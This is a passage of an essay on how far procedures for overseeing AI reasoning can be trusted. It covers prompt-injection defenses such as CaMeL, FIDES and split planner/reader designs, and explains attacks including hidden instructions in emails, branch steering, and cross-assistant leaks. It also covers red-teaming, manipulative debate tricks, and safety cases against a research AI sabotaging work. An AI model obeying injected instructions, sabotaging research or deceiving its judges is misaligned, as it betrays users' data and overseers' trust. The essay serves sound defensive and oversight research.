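The puzzle is an easy case in other ways. Every step has one correct answer, so the software can count votes by exact match. The researchers knew these answers in advance, so they could estimate the error rate before they started. They also put the strategy in every prompt. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish having an insight about how to solve a problem from executing a known solution, and their experiment tested execution. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the models also proposed the divisions and voted on them. They leave open which important problems can't be divided this way.

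### A planner that never reads the message

Software already uses something very like Christiano's pointers to deal with *prompt injection*. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and a language model that was only supposed to read the text follows them.

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models, a design that Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. A *privileged* model plans and can use tools such as email, but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a *quarantined* model, which has no access to tools. The privileged model uses placeholder names to refer to the quarantined model's answers without seeing them, and ordinary software substitutes the real text when it carries out an action.

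CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, has the privileged model write a complete program in advance. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to find the price in the contractor's latest email and send it to her deputy. From her request alone, the planner might write:

1. Fetch the contractor's latest email and call it [email].
2. Ask the quarantined model for the price in [email] and call the answer [price].
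3. Send [price] to Ana's deputy.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the city's accounts, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can't send anything. At worst it puts something false or misleading in [price].

A false value can still do damage in the wrong place, for instance as the address for a confidential message. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks these tags before each tool use, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. Their extension of CaMeL checks the whole plan before it starts. It can require, for example, that a plan get approval before disconnecting a computer from a network. If the plan fails the check, the planner receives an example of how the plan could go wrong and tries again.

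CaMeL's planner resembles Worker 3, who planned her questions about the contractor's argument without opening his phrases. But Worker 3 heard each reply before deciding what to do next, while the planner must write down in advance what to do after a yes and after a no.

Some tasks can't be fully planned before the data is read. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call a task *data independent* if one fixed series of actions would complete it whatever the data contained. Forwarding an email is data independent, but doing everything on today's to-do list isn't, because somebody has to read the list to find out which tools to use. Their system, FIDES, lets a quarantined model read the data and answer the planner in a restricted form, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction.

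### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL's main guarantee is that untrusted text can't add an action to the plan. Researchers have since tried to make such guarantees mathematically exact. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an assistant with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real assistant is secure if it leaks nothing the imaginary one wouldn't. Under this definition, an assistant can send out Ana's calendar if that is its job, and nobody has to list every permitted disclosure.

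Dongol uses a proof assistant to prove or refute security for 25 small example systems. In one result, by the time the model first reads untrusted text, the software has permanently withdrawn every tool that an injected instruction could call. Under the paper's assumptions, no injection can then cause an extra leak through the messages an attacker sees. If the plan withdraws the tools even slightly later, an instruction may get through first. The proofs don't cover injections that cause harmful actions without leaking anything, or mistakes by the planner. A system that refuses every action would also count as secure, so somebody has to check separately that a system is useful.

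Proofs can also fail to describe the software people run. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, identify two ways secrets could leak from CaMeL despite its tags. One exploits steps the program skips, because the tags record only what it does. The other exploits repeated attempts after a refusal, since each refusal can reveal a little about a secret. They built an alternative in Lean, where the machine-checked proofs apply directly to the program that calls the language model.

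A more basic limitation for Ana is that the quarantined model reads the contractor's argument and may be persuaded by it. Dongol notes that when the planner never sees untrusted text, an injection can only corrupt an answer. That is a great improvement if she is worried about stolen accounts, but if she has asked whether the argument is sound, a correct answer is all she wanted. Restricting the model's reply to "yes" or "no" doesn't stop it from giving the wrong one.

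Foerster and colleagues found a similar problem when they adapted CaMeL to assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes branches for whatever might appear. An attacker can't add a branch, but he can steer the assistant into an existing branch that suits him by misleading the model that reads the screen. The researchers call this *branch steering*. Comparing the screen with the web page's underlying code, or asking another model to check, gives only probabilistic protection.

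Meta-execution is also meant to protect the reading of the text, by dividing it among workers. The closest pattern that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe gives each document to a separate model, so that a malicious document can't affect how the system reads the others. But a single model still reads each document in full.

### How much work still gets done

Researchers have tested most of these designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, messaging and banking tasks with attacks planted in the material. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports a test in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. Without attacks, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while the competing design completed 59.

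In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) measured more directly how the checks affect task completion. Their planner also works without seeing any results. Switching on the checks on values reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 0.4% to zero (of 949), but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks stopped about half of all runs, usually because the plan used untrusted information in a sensitive action. Many ordinary tasks, such as paying the amount on an invoice, require this.

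So hiding the text from the planner stopped nearly all of these attacks, and checking the values accounted for much of the lost work. Garby and colleagues similarly say that turning on CaMeL's checks halves the share of banking tasks it completes.

The loss in performance depends on the design and the model. FIDES hides information only when reading it would restrict what the assistant may do next. Costa and colleagues found that, with security policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with a stronger reasoning model, while stopping every attack in the benchmark. Foerster and colleagues' system for computer use kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

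A score of zero successful attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks. Dongol cites research in which attackers who adapted to twelve recent defences got past all of them. Those defences lacked CaMeL's separation, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a fixed list of attacks.

### Secure assistants in an insecure group

Christiano worried that workers who are each safe could form an unsafe group. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) produced a simple case of this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, using three assistants, each protected by CaMeL. One fetched records from a database, another coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The coordinator's planner never saw the records, but its program inserted a summary of them into the request to the third assistant. That assistant treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read an instruction hidden in the records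 and sent private information to an outsider.

No assistant broke its own rules, but text that one assistant treated as untrusted became an instruction when it was passed to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevent this by sending instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, so the receiving planner gets a label instead of the summary. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each assistant protected separately and 0.0% with the separate channels. The change reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly for the strongest models.

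Christiano's labels already allow this separation, but his workers also write to one another in their own words. In the Mill Street run they replied only "yes" or "no", so their replies could carry little of the contractor's text. If Worker 7 had explained her answer by quoting the contractor's premise, Worker 2 would have read it without opening the label.

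## What could justify confidence in a procedure

Each of those three assistants would have passed a test of its own rules, but together they sent private information to an outsider. Accurate test results can therefore give people too much confidence. Dai asked what information could ever make anyone confident that people following instructions would process philosophical arguments safely and correctly. Random tests, hired attackers, a record of right answers and a written case for safety could all contribute to that confidence, but each can miss important failures.

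### A hundred million questions

Christiano proposed searching for attacks directly. At his rate of 200,000 short questions per person per year, 500 people could produce 10⁸ in a year. The work might go faster because one sitting can yield many questions and people need to test only those that look dangerous. Christiano guessed that a little deliberate selection would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. He would have been surprised if the search found an attack on a careful overseer, but he suspected that people could strengthen her against any attack it did find.

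Suppose 10⁸ random questions cause no failures. If a random question causes a failure with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. People could therefore be 95% confident that at most about 3 questions in 10⁸ cause a failure.

That rate is less reassuring for a large tree of workers. Ana's ten-level tree, with three sub-questions per worker, has 88,573 workers, counting her. About eleven million questions to the tree would require 10¹² answers from workers. At 3 failures in 10⁸, 30,000 of those answers could be bad, or one for every 380 questions to the tree. If selection made attacks 100 times easier to find, the same clean result would reduce the 30,000 to 300, but the factor of 100 is a guess.

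The bound also assumes that questions in use come from the same source as the test questions, but an attacker chooses his own. By Christiano's measure of complexity, an attack with a complexity of k bits can raise the failure rate by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. A 10-bit attack would succeed at most about 3 times in 100,000. At 25 bits the limit reaches 100%, so the test no longer guarantees anything. Even an attack as simple as always sending one particular three-word phrase may have a complexity of about 40 bits.

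People could have more confidence in an overseer who reads only two-word phrases from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, because they could test her on all 10⁸ phrases, so an attacker would have no untested input to try. The attacker could still look for a harmful way to combine her harmless answers.

The test also depends on reviewers noticing when a worker fails. They will probably spot a worker who starts sabotaging the group, but they may miss one who accepts a subtly bad moral argument. If they recognise only one failure in ten, the limit rises from 3 in 10⁸ to 30 in 10⁸. If they share the worker's weakness, they will miss all her mistakes, and the test will set no limit.

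### Hired attackers

Companies often hire *red teams*, people who look for weaknesses by attacking a system as an enemy would. This deals with the problem that attackers don't choose their inputs at random, but it is hard to know what to conclude when a red team finds nothing.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that her procedure has a serious weakness. If a team that would find such a weakness 90% of the time finds nothing, she can lower her estimate to 9%. If the team would find it only 5% of the time, she should still put the chance at 49%. The team's report would look the same in both cases, so to know how much it should reassure her, she has to compare the team with a future attacker, which may be a system that nobody has built yet.

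She could plant some weaknesses and count how many the team finds. But planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones, as Wen and colleagues learned from their detector for sabotaged programs.

A successful attack is easier to interpret because a single one can refute a claim of safety. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models write 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of them, one side used a trick: extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies, or an appeal to first impressions. The side using the trick sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Neither side was allowed to invent facts.

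Each of 369 people judged one debate, with a small bonus for naming the culprit. The tricks moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show that any one trick worked by itself.

The researchers left the opposing speeches unchanged when they added a trick, so nobody pointed it out to the judge. A debater who could respond might have undone some of the effect. The researchers also kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six language models towards the manipulated side and moved none away. Searching for attacks this way takes little effort, but it discards any trick that works only on people. The researchers also chose the tricks from published work on bias, so even if none had swayed anyone, that would have been little evidence about weaknesses nobody has described.

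### A record of right answers

Suppose Ana's workers answer 1,000 questions about the condition of the city's pipes. The city then digs them up and finds that 980 answers were right. Ana now has good reason to trust the workers' next answer about a pipe. She has much less reason to trust their answer about what the city owes to residents five hundred years from now, because that question may require different skills.

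A good record can also go out of date. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple methods appeared to help people check a model's answers. It concluded that the people probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. People lose this advantage as models improve, so a method that works today could fail on a later model even if the people and their instructions stay the same.

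Nobody can directly measure performance on the hardest tasks. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers who rely on a model's skills carrying over to such tasks have to predict how it will behave on them.

Researchers could test whether a procedure produces false confidence by using questions that people answered wrongly for a long time. For example, they could give workers only the evidence that physicists had in 1880 and see how sure the workers become that light travels through an ether. But people today already know the answer, and so do language models. A moral version would need a question that almost everyone once got wrong and that is now settled. Slavery is perhaps the best candidate, but everyone who could take the test grew up knowing that it is wrong.

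In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog agrees that the answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable and calls this the biggest part of the challenge. The essay is still fairly optimistic that AI systems could do good philosophy, though it doesn't claim they are guaranteed to succeed. That optimism may be enough reason to try, but it doesn't provide the grounds for confidence that Dai was asking for.

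### A safety case and its human judges

Engineers in industries where accidents can kill people often write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They have to state which evidence each claim depends on. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research.

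The sketch needs four main claims: that training has taught the system to play the debate game well, that playing it well means giving mostly correct answers, that the error rate stays low while the system is in use, and that the remaining errors can't cause a disaster. The second claim depends on the human judges. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out during training, so they concentrate on systematic ones.

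| What the case assumes about judges | Evidence that might support it | What the evidence could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Their systematic errors stay below some limit | Trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics | Errors on other kinds of question; nobody knows how low the limit must be |
| They also judge well where no answer is known | Checks that their verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases | Biases that nobody knows about |
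| A model that stands in for them copies their judgment accurately | Tests showing that the model can't scheme or deceive | The tests may not be convincing for a very capable model |
| Answering only the last small question in each debate is enough | Theoretical arguments about the structure of debate | A word that changes its meaning between steps |

The third assumption matters because training needs far more verdicts than people can give. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped their human judges, but its effect on model judges varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. A debate method that works well with a model judge may therefore work differently with the people the model stands in for.

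Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. They suggest giving judges better tools, choosing the number and type of judges carefully, and letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

The sketch is also much less ambitious than what Dai asked for. It excludes questions that involve value judgments, and it allows some mistakes. Suppose the system makes 1,000 decisions in a run, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and sabotage requires ten wrong decisions. If the errors are independent, only about one run in nine million contains ten or more. But a system that persuades people of a false view about what is worth wanting may need to succeed only once.

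Later work has concentrated on the judges. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the claim that a safety case would have to defend is "M(H) is safe", where H is the people's answers, including their random variation, and M is the full procedure that consults them. M can deal with random variation by asking enough times, but it must also stay safe when H is consistently wrong. In a 2026 analysis cited by Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and others showed that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and argued that a jury of varied judges might reduce the risk.

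Carro and colleagues found some evidence in favor of varied panels of judges. When similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. In varied panels, the pattern reversed. Christiano's workers are copies of one person, so they are about as similar as judges can be.

UK AISI, the government institute where Buhl works, lists human judgment among the problems it wants more research on. It describes the general aim as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. To do this for a moral argument, someone would first have to work out which easier questions it reduces to.

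*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects on safety engineering grounds that AI alignment researchers tend to write safety cases after development, to justify using a system that already exists. In established practice, safety engineers use the case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. For meta-execution, they might start by listing hazards, such as a worker forgetting to ask whether two descriptions refer to the same pipe. They would then record which part of the design prevents each hazard, and revise the design when nothing does.

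### Why Dai wants metaphilosophy

Dai doubted that evidence like this could ever be enough. A system like the one made of Som's copies will encounter philosophical arguments, and he didn't see how anyone without a deep understanding of metaphilosophy could reach strong conclusions about whether it would process them correctly. He found this intuitively obvious but didn't completely rule out some surprising way around it.

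Dai explained more of his reasoning in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), where he compared philosophy to an imaginary machine that, unlike an ordinary computer program, can revise its answer after printing it. The machine solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and the final text is correct, but it never signals that it has finished. Suppose Ana asks one of these machines how much the city owes future residents. It prints "a great deal", changes this to "nothing" a year later, and then changes it back. That may be the final answer, but Ana has no way to know.

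In mathematics, a proof can settle a dispute, perhaps after a round or two of corrections. Dai thought there might be no fixed number of rounds that would settle every philosophical dispute. If so, even a procedure that works perfectly could be giving a wrong answer when somebody checks it.

Dai divided philosophical reasoning into three parts. People propose ideas and objections, they evaluate them, and their earlier thinking changes how they do both. Engineers might train a model to imitate the evaluation and then search for the arguments it rates highest. Dai could not see how anyone could be confident that leaving out the other two parts wouldn't lead to disaster, especially in the long run.

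Meta-execution may leave out some of the same things. A new worker has no memory of earlier questions, so she can't mature as a philosopher does over a career. The group can store what it learns behind labels, but a change in how someone thinks may be hard to write down.

One commenter proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against one another and against human reasoning that the models hadn't seen. People could become more confident if the models continued to accept one another's answers as they improved. Dai replied that these checks could easily miss an error, because the models might fail on a whole class of philosophical problems that nobody would test for, not having realised it existed.

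He wanted people to understand what doing philosophy consists of at least as well as they now understand this for mathematics or science. When he wrote *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* in 2023, he was making little progress on his own and knew of almost nobody else who was interested.

A commenter on that post argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. He recommended practical work such as building a company, which he said had made him much less confused, even about his own values. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had clarified that way. The commenter also thought there might be no correct way to do philosophy. Dai had considered this possibility too and wished more people would study it. If there isn't one, instructions can't help people process philosophical arguments correctly, but Ana would still want protection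 from arguments she would regret accepting.

### Positive arguments and a small core

The participant who proposed the argument about Som hoped to find positive reasons for trusting a system like Christiano's. Logic provides powerful reasons of this kind. A basic system of logic has only a few rules, and people can check that none of them leads from true statements to a false one. They can then conclude, without testing a sample of long proofs, that any proof from true premises has a true conclusion, even if it has a million steps.

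The small core of reasoning that Christiano hoped for could make a similar argument possible. If the core consisted of 10,000 simple questions, people could examine all of them in about 83 hours, at thirty seconds each. Christiano thought that an explicit core would make a system much easier to verify, and that finding one might be the most valuable contribution of researchers who study the philosophical foundations of AI. He didn't expect the core to contain answers to questions such as which theory of decision-making is right.

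Logicians know that their rules have to preserve truth, but it is much less clear what the answers in Christiano's core would have to preserve. Many of the workers' decisions, such as which question to ask next, are neither true nor false. Corrigibility is the obvious candidate, but Christiano had no exact definition of it.

An approximate property is also harder to use in an argument. The argument about Som assumes that *almost* no page can corrupt him. If each page has at most a probability p of doing so, the chance of corruption somewhere in T pages can be as high as p × T. After 10⁸ clean tests, the upper limit on p is 3 in 10⁸, and with that value this bound reaches 100% at about 33 million pages. A longer chain needs a much smaller p than testing on this scale can establish, so people would have to derive it from an explanation of what makes a page corrupting, which is close to what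 Dai said was missing.

### Who judges the case for the procedure

Even if somebody writes a convincing case for meta-execution, people have to decide whether it is right, and their judgment has the same weaknesses that the procedure is supposed to guard against. If they need a safe procedure for evaluating arguments, they seem to need one for evaluating this argument, and then another for evaluating the argument for that procedure.

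As a general objection, this would rule out too much. Nobody had a trusted thermometer to check the first ones against. People compared several with one another, with melting ice and with their own sense of hot and cold, and gradually learned which to rely on. The objection applies equally to Dai's alternative, because an account of metaphilosophy would itself be a philosophical argument that people could wrongly accept. So the regress gives no reason to prefer metaphilosophy to meta-execution.

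The case for a procedure can also be much easier to judge than everything the procedure will later handle. Mathematicians who use Lean rely on a fairly small program, its kernel, to check each proof. Once they trust the kernel, they can accept a formal proof from somebody they don't trust. Similarly, 500 people could spend a year on a single argument for meta-execution, whereas a worker in meta-execution might spend thirty seconds on a question. They could also do this before anyone builds a system that can search for whatever would persuade them.

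They lose that last advantage if AI systems help to write the case. Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI-generated safety research to be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They also warn that people could combine individually correct results into an overconfident assessment of safety. Suppose five studies each have a 30% chance of missing a fatal flaw. If the studies are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 400. If one model designed all five and they share a blind spot, that chance could be 30%. Ana should also ask whether her own tests, red teams and safety case share a blind spot, since the same people may have designed all of them.

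Human reviewers can share a blind spot too. If a committee whose members all had Coppée's blind spot approved a bad betting manual, they would find out when they started losing money, but nothing comparable would alert them to a bad manual for moral arguments. In an interview published by Forethought, Fin Moorhouse was sceptical that repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to. The interview also discussed whether people could recognise an AI system that was better than any human at philosophy, since they might not be able to judge its work.

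The regress is therefore an ordinary difficulty where the world eventually corrects people's mistakes, but it is more serious where only their own judgment can. How much it matters also depends on whether they can still change course. When asked why bad philosophical arguments worried him more than economic policies that only look good, Dai answered that people can probably recover from bad economic policies. If meta-execution gives Ana bad advice about a main, the street floods and she can replace the pipe. But if it persuades the city to adopt a charter that nobody can ever amend, the city can't fix a flaw that a philosopher finds fifty years later.
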